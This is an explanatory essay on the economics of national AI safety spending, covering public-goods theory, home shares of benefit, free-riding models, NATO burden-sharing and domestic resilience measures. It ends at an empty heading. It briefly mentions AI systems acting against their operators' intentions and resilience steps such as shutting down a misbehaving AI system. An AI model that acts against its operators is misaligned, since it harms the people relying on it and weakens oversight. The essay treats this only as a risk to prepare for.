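# Which National AI Safety Spending Benefits Mainly the Country That Pays, and Which Benefits Everyone

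## What it means for a safety benefit to stay at home

National AI safety spending is public money that a government uses to prevent or limit harm from artificial intelligence, whether from accidents, misuse, or systems that act against their operators' intentions. It can pay for backup equipment at power stations, which keeps electricity running for the people connected to them, most of whom live in the country that paid. It can also fund research papers on how to train AI models, which are as useful in Nairobi or Seoul as in the city where they were written. Economists have long studied this difference in defence, public health and climate policy, and most of their vocabulary fits AI well.

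Governments spend on AI safety in four main ways. The first is domestic resilience, a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to AI-related harm. This includes hardening water and power systems against AI-assisted cyberattacks. The second is laboratory security, which protects AI developers' models, code and staff against theft, sabotage and spying. Thieves' main target is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. The third is regulation of domestic AI developers, for which governments pay people to write rules, test models and enforce compliance. The fourth is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

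### Rivalry and excludability

Economists sort goods by two properties. The first is rivalry. A good is rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a grain of rice, which Sally can't have once Bob has eaten it. A Bruckner symphony is not rivalrous, because Sally can listen to it without leaving less for Bob. In 1954 Paul Samuelson, who usually gets the credit for the modern theory of public goods, wrote of goods that "all enjoy in common" because one person's consumption takes nothing from anyone else's.

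Richard Musgrave added the second property in 1959. A good is excludable if its provider can keep others from enjoying it. A landowner can fence a field. Someone who pays for a streetlight cannot stop the neighbours from walking home by it. Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of good:

| | Rivalrous | Non-rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| Excludable | Private goods: rice, land, an hour of a safety researcher's time | Club goods: a film in a cinema, a testing method that a government keeps secret |
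| Non-excludable | Common-pool resources: fish stocks | Public goods: street lighting, national defence, a published research finding |

A good can move from one category to another. Anyone with a receiver could once listen to the radio, but technology later let broadcasters shut out people who had not paid. Law also matters. A car is a private good partly because locks are cheap and partly because the police pursue thieves. Excludability is therefore partly a choice. A single line of work can also fall into more than one category. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues observe in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that the inputs to AI safety research, such as computing power, funding and specialist staff, are rivalrous and excludable, while the knowledge it produces is often neither.

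The table leaves out scale. Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods* gives the orthodox definition of a pure public good as one to which everyone in "the relevant community" has equal access, but the definition does not specify how large that community is. Fire protection in Lower Manhattan is a public good for the people who live there, but it does not benefit the Bronx. Morrissey's *Defining International Public Goods* describes a spectrum from local through national and regional to global, with no clear lines between them. All countries can enjoy a global public good at once, and none can be excluded.

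### Place-bound and withheld benefits

When a government pays to harden its power grid, the added security is a public good within the country, much like national defence. The utility can disconnect a household that doesn't pay its bills, but it can't protect some of the households it serves from an attack on the grid and not others. Protecting one household also doesn't reduce the protection available to another. The same is true of most domestic resilience.

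People abroad gain little from this benefit because the thing it protects is in the country that pays. "Place-bound" is a more accurate name for it than "excludable", since no fence, licence or secrecy order keeps foreigners out, and a tourist gets the same steady supply as everyone else in the country.

CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures* explains that for a public bad, such as an epidemic, the counterpart of excludability is whether people can escape its effects. Polio became "excludable" in this sense once a vaccine existed. Similarly, domestic resilience protects one country's residents from a cyberattack that could hit any country, but leaves everyone else as exposed as before. A benefit can also stay at home because its owner chooses not to share it. A vaccinated person's immunity can't be transferred to anyone else, but the owner of the vaccine's formula can publish it or keep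 it secret.

A classified safety method resembles the formula. Suppose a government laboratory finds a dependable way to tell when an AI model is hiding a dangerous ability, and then classifies the method. Every country could use it at once without reducing its value to the others. The benefit stays at home only because an official decided to withhold it, so "excludable" is the right word here. Blomquist and colleagues see good reason to expect such decisions. Countries may want to keep safety tools private to hold on to a technological lead, even where sharing would make AI safer for everyone. Some tools, such as better methods for reading what goes on inside a model, can improve oversight but also help build more powerful and riskier applications, which gives a security ministry another motive to keep them secret.

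Withheld methods and place-bound benefits look alike in a budget, since in both cases the money is spent at home and foreigners get little. But a government can share a withheld method for roughly the cost of publishing it, while it can share a hardened grid only by building another one elsewhere at full price. Withholding a method therefore wastes value that the world could have had for almost nothing, though the government may think its lead over rivals is worth the loss. A place-bound benefit involves no such waste. Secret methods also leak, unlike spare transformers. Blomquist and colleagues expect that advances in AI safety techniques will eventually shape practice across the field, even where intellectual property rules restrict them for a time.

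A rough test of whether a benefit is withheld or place-bound is to ask if people abroad would be better off were the government to lift every restriction on the programme and publish everything it has. If they would, the government was withholding something, and if nothing would change for them, the benefit was place-bound. Plenty of programmes would show some of both, and many also help foreigners from the start. Spending that yields both a home benefit and a global benefit is a mixed good, which economists also call a joint product or an impure public good.

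### The self-interested state and the home share

To see what national interest alone would pay for, we can model a self-interested state, meaning a government that counts only the costs and benefits to its own residents. No actual country fits this model, though real governments do argue about how close to it they should come. In the United States, the argument has concerned Circular A-4, the budget office's manual for weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the 2023 edition told agencies to consider all relevant effects of a rule, which in some cases could include effects on noncitizens living abroad. It also recommended that an agency with a global analysis add a separate one for US citizens and residents, where their share of the effects could be separated out. A White House (2025) order then directed the budget office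 to revoke that edition, and the Center for Progressive Reform, a US policy group, reports that the 2003 version is back in force.

An agency that followed the 2023 advice would have had, more or less, the two numbers behind the central measure here. The home benefit of a programme is the part of its benefit that goes to residents of the country that pays. The home share is that part as a fraction of the total:

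home share = home benefit ÷ benefit to the whole world

If a programme brings $90 million of benefit to residents and $10 million to people elsewhere, its home share is 90 percent. The effect on other countries is called a spillover. If the spillover is harmful, the home share can exceed 100 percent. For example, a programme that brings $100 million of benefit at home but causes $20 million of damage abroad has a net worldwide benefit of $80 million, so its home share is 125 percent.

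Preventing global catastrophes is the clearest case in which a low share of the benefit stays at home. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley begin their case for US government spending with the danger to Americans now alive. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 percent for an AI catastrophe, 3 percent for an engineered pandemic and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Treating the risks as independent, they get a combined risk of at least 17 percent for the century, or about 1.85 percent per decade if it is spread evenly. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so each American's chance of dying this way within ten years is about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The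 estimates are guesses about unprecedented events, and the one for AI is the most speculative, as Shulman and Thornley acknowledge.

A programme that lowered this risk would protect everybody. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so about 4 percent of the benefit of an American programme would stay at home if everyone gains equally and each life counts the same. The share would be under 1 percent for Britain and close to 18 percent for India. Measuring benefits by what people would pay for safety raises the share for rich countries, whose residents can afford to pay more for the same reduction in risk.

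Each programme has its own home share, and its budget label is a poor guide to it. One resilience fund might buy spare transformers and also pay engineers to repair control software that grids in forty countries use. The home share would be near 100 percent for the transformers but might be small for the software repair once it is released. A regulator can forbid a company to sell a risky model at home, which mainly protects residents, or make the company train the model differently, which protects customers everywhere. Alignment research has a low home share if the researchers publish their results and a much higher one if their government classifies them. Home shares also change over time. Blomquist and colleagues note that the Three Mile Island nuclear accident first led to safety improvements in the United States and only later contributed to international standards.

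### When to stop spending

Safety programmes usually start with the cheapest and most useful work, so each further dollar buys a little less than the one before. The best point to stop spending is different for a self-interested state than for the world as a whole.

For the world, the last dollar is worth spending if it brings at least one dollar of benefit summed over all countries. This is Samuelson's condition. The benefits add up because the good is non-rivalrous, so the same dollar's worth of research serves every country at once. Write *b*₁ for the benefit that the last dollar brings to country 1, *b*₂ for country 2, and so on through all *n* countries. Spending should rise until

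*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ = 1

A self-interested state looks at only one term in that sum. It stops when the last dollar yields one dollar at home:

*b*(home) = 1

The home share links the two rules. If a fraction *h* of the last dollar's benefit stays at home, the state stops spending when that dollar still brings the world 1/*h* dollars of benefit. Here *h* is the share at the margin, which equals the home share of the whole programme as long as the split between home and abroad stays the same as spending grows. With a home share of 90 percent, the state stops when another dollar would bring the world about $1.11, which is close to the right stopping point. With a home share of 4 percent, it stops when another dollar would bring the world $25.

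How much a state leaves unspent depends on how fast returns fall. In a hypothetical programme, the benefit of the next dollar to the world is $1 billion divided by the amount already spent, so after $100 million the next dollar is worth $10. The best total for the world would be $1 billion. A state with a home share of 90 percent would spend $900 million, and one with a home share of 4 percent would spend $40 million. If returns fell more steeply, the two amounts would be closer together, but the state with the smaller share would still spend less.

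A self-interested state can still have reason to fund programmes with a low home share, because it cares about the benefit at home per dollar. A programme that returns $100 to the world for each dollar spent, with 4 percent staying at home, gives residents $4. One that returns $2, with 95 percent staying at home, gives them $1.90, so the state funds the first programme before the second. This is how Shulman and Thornley can argue from the interests of people alive today that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes than they do. The home share shows how far such a state's spending will fall short of what would be best for the world, not whether it will spend at all.

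### Ignoring spillovers and free-riding

People often use "free-riding" for any case in which a country pays too little for something that benefits others. The term then covers two different situations, and an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates both after a small change. Bob and Sally could build a radio station for 150. Each values it at 100, so together they would gain 50. If they split the bill, each gains 25. If one pays alone, the payer loses 50 and the other gains 100. Two countries could face the same choice.

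Neither country will build the station alone, because it costs 150 and would bring that country only 100 in benefits. Neither will contribute if the other is paying, because it would get the full 100 for free. So each pays nothing, whatever the other does. The station goes unbuilt because each government ignores spillovers, meaning it leaves the other country's 100 out of its calculation.

If the cost fell to 80, either country would build the station by itself and come out 20 ahead. But if one had already built it, the other would do best to pay nothing and still get the full 100, so one country's payment would depend on the other's. This is free-riding in the strict sense, which means paying less because others' spending already provides the benefit.

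The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, mixes spillovers with free-riding in a few lines on why countries underspend on survival. Leigh describes spillovers when he points out that the gains from reducing the risk cross borders while the costs fall on national budgets. He then turns to free-riding, adding that each government "has reason to hope that others will pay" for safer laboratories and stronger AI safeguards. A state can create spillovers for others while also free-riding on what they spend.

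Ignoring spillovers and free-riding lead to different responses when a foreign government raises its budget. A state that merely ignores spillovers keeps its own spending the same, so the new foreign money is a net addition. A state that free-rides cuts its own spending, which offsets some of the increase. It can do so only if the foreign programme replaces part of what it would otherwise have paid for itself. Published alignment research can do that, but a neighbour's hardened grid mostly cannot, because it protects the neighbour's power supply.

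## How the home share of a benefit changes the incentive to free-ride

When other countries spend more on AI safety, a state that free-rides may cut its own budget by anywhere from almost nothing to the full amount of the increase. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists free-riding on others' safety investments among the reasons countries and companies fail to adopt measures that would benefit everyone. The strength of the temptation to free-ride depends on what else a state gets for its money, and a small model is enough to work it out.

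### A model of contributions

Suppose several self-interested states can fund the same kind of programme. State *i* pays *x*ᵢ, and all states together pay *X*. This total produces a global benefit, *G*(*X*), and the residents of state *i* receive a fixed share of it, *s*ᵢ. A foreign dollar adds as much to the global benefit as a dollar from state *i*. State *i*'s own payment may also give its residents a home-only benefit, *p*(*x*ᵢ), which foreign money does not increase. With published safety research, for example, the global benefit is safer AI models everywhere, and the home-only benefit might be a pool of trained researchers who can advise the country's ministries.

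After paying its bill, the state gains

*s*ᵢ·*G*(*X*) + *p*(*x*ᵢ) − *x*ᵢ

Write *G*′ for the benefit that the next dollar adds to *G*, and *p*′ for what it adds to *p*. The state keeps spending until the next dollar brings its residents exactly one dollar:

*p*′(*x*ᵢ) + *s*ᵢ·*G*′(*X*) = 1

This is the self-interested state's stopping rule from before, with the home benefit split into two parts.

Now let the other states raise their combined spending, *Y*, by a small amount d*Y*. State *i* responds by changing its own payment by d*x*ᵢ, so the total changes by d*x*ᵢ + d*Y*. The rule has to hold again once the state has adjusted, which means that the changes in its two terms must cancel out:

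*p*″·d*x*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ·*G*″·(d*x*ᵢ + d*Y*) = 0

Here *p*″ and *G*″ measure how fast the return on the next dollar changes as spending grows. They are negative when returns fall and zero when returns stay constant. Solving for the state's response gives

d*x*ᵢ/d*Y* = −*s*ᵢ·*G*″ / (*p*″ + *s*ᵢ·*G*″)

If there is no home-only benefit, *p*″ is zero and the response is −1. The state cuts its own spending by one dollar for every extra dollar that foreigners spend, so total spending does not change.

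The response is also −1 if the home-only benefit is constant, say 60 cents for each dollar however much the state spends, even though the state then has its own reason to pay. The state spends until its share of the global benefit from another dollar falls to 40 cents, which happens at one particular level of total spending by all countries. If foreigners push the total a dollar above that level, the state's last dollar returns less than it costs, so the state cuts its own spending by a dollar.

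In this model, only a home-only benefit with diminishing returns softens the response. As the state cuts back, each dollar it withdraws would have brought more at home than the one before, so it stops before it has offset the whole foreign increase. If a programme's benefit is entirely local, *s*ᵢ is zero and so is the response, as with the neighbour's hardened grid.

A state also can't cut more than it was paying. Once its payment reaches zero, any further foreign money is a net addition.

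### Three states, one programme

As an example, let the global benefit be *G* = 20√*X*, with all amounts in billions of dollars. The next dollar spent is then worth 10/√*X* dollars to the world. A large state receives 25 percent of the benefit, a middle state 15 percent and a small state 5 percent. The rest of the world receives the remaining 55 percent and pays nothing. The table shows what each state spends under three assumptions about the home-only benefit.

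| Home-only benefit | Large state | Middle state | Small state | Total | Best total for the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 0 | 0 | 6.25 | 100 |
| Constant, 60 cents per dollar | 39.1 | 0 | 0 | 39.1 | 625 |
| Diminishing, *p* = 2√*x*ᵢ | 9.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 13.7 | 138 |

With no home-only benefit, the large state stops spending at $6.25 billion, where 0.25 × 10/√*X* = 1. At that point another dollar would bring the middle state 60 cents and the small state 20 cents, so neither spends anything. Alone, the middle state would have spent $2.25 billion and the small one $0.25 billion. The large state's spending produces $50 billion of benefit for the world. The large state gets $12.5 billion of that, or $6.25 billion after its costs, while the middle state gets $7.5 billion without spending anything.

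A constant home-only return of 60 cents per dollar raises the large state's spending sixfold, to about $39 billion. The other two states still pay nothing, since another dollar would bring the middle state only 84 cents and the small one 68. The programme is also worth more to the world as a whole, so the best total rises to $625 billion. Actual spending is 6.25 percent of the best total with or without this return, so the home-only benefit has increased the budget without making any state less inclined to free-ride.

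When the home-only benefit diminishes, a state's first dollars return more than a dollar each at home, and the return falls to one dollar once the state has spent $1 billion. Each state would therefore spend $1 billion even without the global benefit, so all three keep spending. Together they spend $13.7 billion, and the large state pays 70 percent of that instead of all of it. At that total, each state's next dollar returns one dollar. For the large state, about 68 cents comes from the global benefit and 32 cents from the home-only one, and the proportions differ for the other two. If these three states did all the spending, the best total for the world would be about $138 billion, so they reach about 10 percent of it.

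The states still free-ride. If each were the only one spending, the large state would spend $12.25 billion, the middle one $6.25 billion and the small one $2.25 billion. If a country outside the group then added a dollar, and the spending of the others stayed fixed, the large state would cut its own spending by about 59 cents, the middle state by 12 cents and the small state by less than 2 cents. The small state barely responds because almost all the benefit it gets from its last dollar is home-only. After all three states have adjusted to one another, total spending is up by about 38 cents, whereas under the other two assumptions it would not have risen at all.

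A state can therefore free-ride even when its home share is high. With the constant benefit, the home share of the large state's last dollar is about 45 percent, and the state offsets foreign money completely. With the diminishing benefit, the home share is only about 33 percent, but the state offsets just part of the foreign money. The home share determines how much a state is willing to spend, while how quickly the home-only benefit diminishes determines how much the state cuts its spending when others pay.

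The same problem arises in charity. In the pure model, donors reduce their gifts by a dollar for each dollar the government gives to the same cause. Andreoni showed in papers from 1989 and 1990 that donors cut back by less if giving has private value to them, such as a "warm glow". He had earlier argued that under the pure model the fraction of people who give should shrink towards zero as an economy grows, which is hard to reconcile with the existence of the American Red Cross. Likewise, without a home-only benefit, all but one of the three states stop giving.

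### NATO's budgets in the 1960s

The best-known test of this reasoning is *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966), which tries to explain why the United States carried so much of NATO's costs when its European allies were closer to the front line and less able to defend themselves. Olson and Zeckhauser thought national interest was enough to explain it, though many people at the time put it down to American generosity or European irresponsibility. Forces that deter an attack on one ally also deter attacks on the others, so each ally gets a fraction of the benefit of its own army but pays the whole cost.

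They illustrated the point with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. In the simplest version, Big Atlantis buys all the defence and Little Atlantis buys none, like the large state and its partners above. The result is less extreme when income effects are included, because free protection, like a rise in income, leaves an ally with more money to spend, and it spends some of that money on defence. The three-state example leaves this effect out, so it overstates how completely real governments would offset each other's spending.

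If larger countries value the alliance's protection more, they should spend a larger percentage of their income on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser checked this against figures for 1964:

| Country | Gross national product ($ billion) | Defence budget (% of GNP) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 569.0 | 9.0 |
| Germany | 88.9 | 5.5 |
| United Kingdom | 79.5 | 7.0 |
| France | 73.4 | 6.7 |
| Italy | 43.6 | 4.1 |
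| Canada | 38.1 | 4.4 |
| Netherlands | 15.0 | 4.9 |
| Belgium | 13.4 | 3.7 |
| Denmark | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Turkey | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Norway | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Greece | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Portugal | 2.9 | 7.7 |
| Luxembourg | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.49, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. It is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and the correlation in the 1960 data was stronger, at 0.635. Larger members also tended to have richer citizens, but allowing for income per person did not weaken the relation. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that the large members carried a disproportionate share of the burden.

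They found similar patterns in United Nations contributions and foreign aid. Among 97 UN members in 1961, larger economies paid a higher share of their assessed contributions, sometimes more than the full amount. Larger donors also gave a higher percentage of their income in foreign aid, though the relation was clearly significant in only one of the two datasets.

Fourteen countries are a small sample, and the United States kept a large military partly for reasons that had little to do with NATO. The test also assumes that benefits rise with national income, because nobody could observe what each ally's protection was worth to it. The comparison between NATO's armies and its shared infrastructure is more persuasive, since the same countries took part in both. Each ally paid the full cost of any extra soldiers, but the members split the cost of depots and pipelines by negotiated percentages.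 In 1960 the United States had about 63 percent of the allies' combined national income. It accounted for about 74 percent of their military budgets but only 37 percent of infrastructure costs. Norway, with about 0.5 percent of the income, accounted for 0.3 percent of military budgets and 2.2 percent of infrastructure costs.

The reason is that cost-sharing lowers what each country pays for an extra dollar of spending. In the three-state example, suppose that every country, including those in the rest of the world, paid for each extra dollar in proportion to its share of the benefit. The large state would pay 25 cents and receive 25 percent of the benefit. Like every other country, it would want total spending to grow until the next dollar produced one dollar of benefit worldwide, which happens at $100 billion. Olson and Zeckhauser recommended such arrangements over moral pressure, which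 they expected to be divisive and achieve little. Their evidence can't isolate the effect of cost-sharing, though. NATO built its depots and pipelines in continental Europe, and they eventually became the property of the host countries, many of them small. As Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledged, those countries were also paying for something they would own.

They allowed for one exception to disproportionate burdens. In an all-out war, a country may want so much more defence that it spends everything it gains from its allies' help on additional defence. Britain maintained or even increased its war effort between 1941 and 1944, while the United States was mobilising. A government that came to see AI as a threat to its survival might respond to foreign safety spending in the same way, and the model above would then overestimate how much that government would cut its own spending.

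### From shared deterrence to mixed goods

Portugal fits the theory worst, with the second-smallest economy in the table but the second-highest defence burden. Leaving it out and ranking the other thirteen countries again raises the correlation from 0.49 to about 0.73. Olson and Zeckhauser explained that Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola, then its colony, and that the troops it raised for that war may have strengthened NATO as a by-product. This would make its military spending a mixed good, with benefits for both Portugal and the alliance.

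Olson and Zeckhauser concluded from this that an alliance can have more soldiers when its members get on badly, because allies who distrust each other keep larger forces for their own purposes. They wondered how small the minor members' armies would be without "their private fears and quarrels", and warned that too much unity might prove expensive for the United States.

They expected home-only benefits to bring total spending closer to the best level and spread the burden more evenly. The three-state example supports this only when the home-only benefit has diminishing returns. If the returns are constant, the large state pays more but its partners still pay nothing.

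Later economists made the mixed good their standard model of alliances, partly because the allies had changed what they were buying. In the 1950s NATO relied mainly on the threat of American nuclear retaliation, which protected all members at once and came close to a pure public good. In 1967 it adopted flexible response, a strategy of first trying to meet an attack with conventional forces. A division stationed on one stretch of border leaves fewer troops for the others, and a country can also use its soldiers to guard its own coast or help after a flood. Todd Sandler and Keith Hartley, who surveyed this research in 2001, reported that the link between a member's size and its burden weakened after the late 1960s.

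In their survey, Sandler and Hartley also argued that an ally's burden matches the benefits it receives more closely when excludable benefits make up a larger share of everything its spending produces. As that share approaches 100 percent, the reason to free-ride disappears, because an ally that does not pay gets little. They counted a benefit as excludable if it stayed with the country that paid, so the category includes benefits tied to a place, such as a guarded coastline.

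This fits the model, in which home benefits spread the burden only if they diminish as spending rises. Most military benefits at home probably do, since a coast needs only so many patrol boats. A subsidy or prestige project whose benefit grows in proportion to spending would not spread the burden, however large its home share. The effects are also different when home-only benefits come from a separate programme, such as a national missile shield, that competes with the shared effort for money.

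### When one state pays for everyone

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a public good to provide it even if that member has to pay the full cost. The two countries that each valued a radio station at 100 were a privileged group when the station cost 80, but not when it cost 150.

The economist Scott Barrett applies the idea to countries in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). He starts with goods that the world either has or lacks, such as a vaccine. If one country would gain more from the good than its whole cost, someone will probably supply it, quite possibly that country alone. Polio vaccines met this condition. The March of Dimes, a private American foundation, funded the research to benefit Americans, and the whole world now uses the vaccines.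 If the good costs more than any single country would gain but less than all countries would gain together, they have to pool their money, as European governments did for the particle physics laboratory CERN and a wider group is doing for the ITER fusion reactor. Vaccines against tropical diseases are harder to fund because the countries that need them are poor.

The smaller a country's home share, the larger a programme's worldwide benefit must be, relative to its cost, for the country to gain by paying the whole bill. By the same arithmetic as in the stopping rule, a country with a 4 percent home share gains only if the worldwide benefit is more than 25 times the cost.

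Research and most other safety work can grow in small steps, and a privileged group does not secure the right amount of such goods. With no home-only benefit, the three states are a privileged group because the large state pays regardless of what the others do. But the large state stops at $6.25 billion, while the best total is $100 billion.

Even an all-or-nothing good with a willing payer can come close to failing. The campaign to eradicate smallpox received about $98 million in international assistance over roughly ten years. Eradication then saved the United States about $150 million a year, so it could have funded all of that assistance alone and recovered the money within a year. The whole world gained about $1.35 billion a year, and Barrett puts the ratio of benefits to costs at 459 to 1. Yet the campaign had barely enough money. The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health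 Organization, required its members to provide about a third of the assistance, and Barrett calls what countries gave beyond that "miserly". The campaign was also difficult because smallpox had to disappear from every country, including some at war.

### How countries' efforts combine

In the model so far, only the total matters. Many global public goods work differently, and the incentive to free-ride changes with them. Barrett later sorted them into five types in his book *Why Cooperate?*. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, reproduced his classification and applied it to AI. The fifth type, coordination, covers shared standards such as time measurement. Countries want to follow a standard that others use, so free-riding is a minor problem there. The other four are as follows:

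| Type | Supply depends on | Example | How a state can free-ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The largest single effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Waiting for another capable country to act |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Eradicating a disease | Little to gain, since a country that does too little holds back its own benefit too |
| Aggregate effort | The sum of all efforts | Cutting greenhouse gases | Cutting its own effort as others increase theirs |
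| Mutual restraint | Countries refraining from something | Not using nuclear weapons | Going ahead while others hold back |

**Aggregate effort** is the case modelled above. Barrett adds that trade can make free-riding worse. A country that limits pollution raises costs for its own industry, which gives polluting firms abroad an advantage. Foreign emissions may then rise even if no foreign government changes its policy.

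With a **single best effort**, a smaller payment adds nothing to a larger one, so waiting is more attractive. Suppose the same three states get no home-only benefits and only the largest payment counts. As before, the large state may pay $6.25 billion while the others pay nothing. But there is now a second stable outcome, in which the middle state pays $2.25 billion and the large state pays nothing. The large state then gets $7.5 billion of benefit for free, while running the better programme itself would leave it with only $6.25 billion after costs, so it prefers to wait. Under aggregate effort it would have added $4 billion to the middle state's money, but here it would have to start from zero. Several countries that could each afford to act may therefore leave the job to one another, and the country that finally acts may do less than another would have done.

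This reasoning applies most directly to a single finished object, such as a system for deflecting asteroids. Barrett also lists knowledge as a single best effort, because one country's discovery can serve all the others. But research also accumulates, and ten modest findings may together be worth more than the best of them. The more research accumulates in this way, the closer it comes to aggregate effort.

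With **weakest-link** goods, a country spends more when other countries do, rather than less. Suppose only the three states matter and each gets its share of a benefit that depends on the lowest of their payments. The small state wants to pay no more than $0.25 billion, and the other two match it and stop because anything more would be wasted. If the small state raised its payment, they would raise theirs too. But all three could stay at a low level, because none gains by raising its payment first. At $0.25 billion, one more dollar from every state would bring the large state $5 in benefits, so it would gain even if it paid all $3 itself. Rich countries have a similar reason to pay for disease control in poor ones.

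Barrett's analysis of disease eradication shows that a country may still be tempted to hold out even when success depends on every country. Once all the others have eliminated a disease, the last one has a strong incentive to eliminate it too, because doing so would usually end the need for vaccination everywhere, including at home. But a country that suffers little from the disease and vaccinates few people may not find this worth the cost, so the others have to pay it or put pressure on it. Barrett also expects governments to underspend on preventing bioterrorism and stockpile vaccines for their own people instead, because no country can count on all the others to prevent an attack, and each gets only a fraction of the benefit of its own prevention.

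**Mutual restraint** requires little government spending. A country gives up an advantage, such as a weapon or a cheaper way to produce something, and it can benefit from others' restraint while showing none itself. Agreements therefore need some way to punish those who break them. This can be simple between two countries. If the United States and Canada agree to clean up the Great Lakes, each can threaten to resume polluting if the other does, and the threat is believable because neither wants to clean up alone. In a larger group, resuming pollution to punish one member hurts all the others, so they may not do it. For example, other countries carried out the Kyoto Protocol on climate change after the United States had refused to join. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did better. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and after 1990 it also compensated developing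 countries for the extra costs of joining.

Some apparent free-riding on restraint may really be distrust. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares the choice between slowing AI development for safety and accelerating it with older problems such as arms races and climate change, in which each country is usually thought to do better by arming or polluting whatever the others do. The paper suggests that AI may instead be an assurance problem, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the others would too. In that case, punishment matters less and verification matters more, but the paper notes that software is hard to verify. The paper argues for this reading without deriving it from measured payoffs, so how far real governments would hold back remains an open question.

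The same project can involve more than one type. AI Impacts considered a future in which governments lead development of AI far more capable than people. It classed the technical work of making such a system safe as a single best effort, which at least one government would probably seriously attempt if there were no race. Keeping a government from using the system for its own country's benefit alone would take mutual restraint. Governments that expect this restraint to fail have reason to race. AI Impacts feared that they would then put speed ahead of the technical safety work, even though one country could have done that work for everyone.

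## Domestic resilience: protection that mostly stays at home

A government that expects other countries to race ahead with AI can still prepare its own hospitals, power stations and emergency services for the consequences. It can do this without anyone else's agreement, and most of the benefit goes to the people who pay. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) review the options in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

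### What the money buys

Bengio and colleagues list separate measures for resisting, absorbing, recovering from and adapting to a shock. To resist an AI-assisted biological attack, for example, companies that make DNA to order can check each request for dangerous sequences, which may stop the attack before it begins. If it goes ahead, early detection, contact tracing and quarantine limit the damage while the disease is spreading. Stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics speed recovery, and stronger international biosecurity rules leave everyone less exposed afterwards.

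Governments and companies can defend against cyberattacks by requiring a second proof of identity at login and by isolating infected systems while backup systems keep essential services running. If they also keep offline copies of their data, they can rebuild without paying a ransom. Measures against AI-generated fakes include media literacy classes, detection software, correction notices and liability laws.

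Most of these measures are older than today's AI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, concentrates on incidents that AI systems cause themselves. A company could cap the number of orders an AI agent places per hour, so that a mistake doesn't produce thousands of them. A data centre could add a way to shut down one customer's misbehaving system without cutting off the rest. Infrastructure operators could keep manual or older ways of running their systems alongside newer ones, although maintaining both costs more. Emergency services would also need new skills, because after a blackout caused by AI, the lines might be undamaged and the repair might involve clearing bad data from the power company's management systems.

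There is little concrete evidence of how well most of these measures work against AI-related harm, and Bengio and colleagues call current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Response plans for cyber incidents are fairly mature, but the detection of AI-generated content is still at an early stage. Even in familiar disasters, the value of one measure can depend on another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept staff from getting to work.

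*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of a country's readiness, covering how vulnerable it is, how well it could cope just after a shock, and how well it is adapting over the longer term. A trial with public data on Australia pointed to some gaps, such as in medical stockpiles and in screening purchases of chemical and biological materials. But the trial couldn't show whether Australia was resilient enough, because there was no agreed standard and there were no comparable scores for other countries. A government can therefore be fairly sure that a backup system will mostly benefit its own country while having little idea how large the benefit will be.

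### Where the benefits go

Grouping the measures by function doesn't show who gains from them. The table sorts some typical programmes by where their benefits go.

| Programme | What stays at home | What reaches other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Backup power and manual controls for hospitals and grids | Almost everything | Steadier supply for neighbours on the same grid |
| Offline copies of public records | Almost everything | Very little |
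| Media literacy classes | Residents who are harder to fool | Teaching materials, mainly where people speak the same language |
| Vaccines | The doses, unless the country sells or donates them | The formula, if published, and slower spread of the disease |
| Early detection of pathogens | Time to prepare local hospitals | The warning, if the government shares it |
| Screening of DNA orders | The country's own share of the protection | Protection from any outbreak that screening prevents |
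| Repairs to widely used software | Protection for users at home | Protection for users everywhere else |

Equipment and trained staff mostly serve the place where they are, while information can serve every country at once. A programme that pays for both, such as vaccine development, is a mixed good. DNA screening is harder to classify. An outbreak that it prevents could have spread to any country, so the home share of the benefit is low. But if only one country screens orders, an attacker may use a supplier abroad, which makes the protection close to a weakest-link good. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, therefore calls for screening DNA orders globally.

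Local protection can also help foreigners by stopping an incident from spreading. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted businesses in many countries. Jackson uses the case to show how one company's error can spread through its customers. A bank or port that can quickly cut itself off from a failing system protects its own business and avoids passing the failure on. The country that pays for this protection still gets the same benefit, though its share of the total is slightly smaller because foreigners benefit too.

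In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues warn that the benefits of resilience are spread widely, so individual organisations may spend too little on it. A hospital that buys a generator pays the full price, but patients, insurers and neighbouring hospitals share the benefit. Nearly all of them are in the same country, so a self-interested state would count their gains when deciding whether to subsidise the generator. A national government can therefore correct most of the underinvestment in this kind of resilience by itself.

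### Project Glasswing

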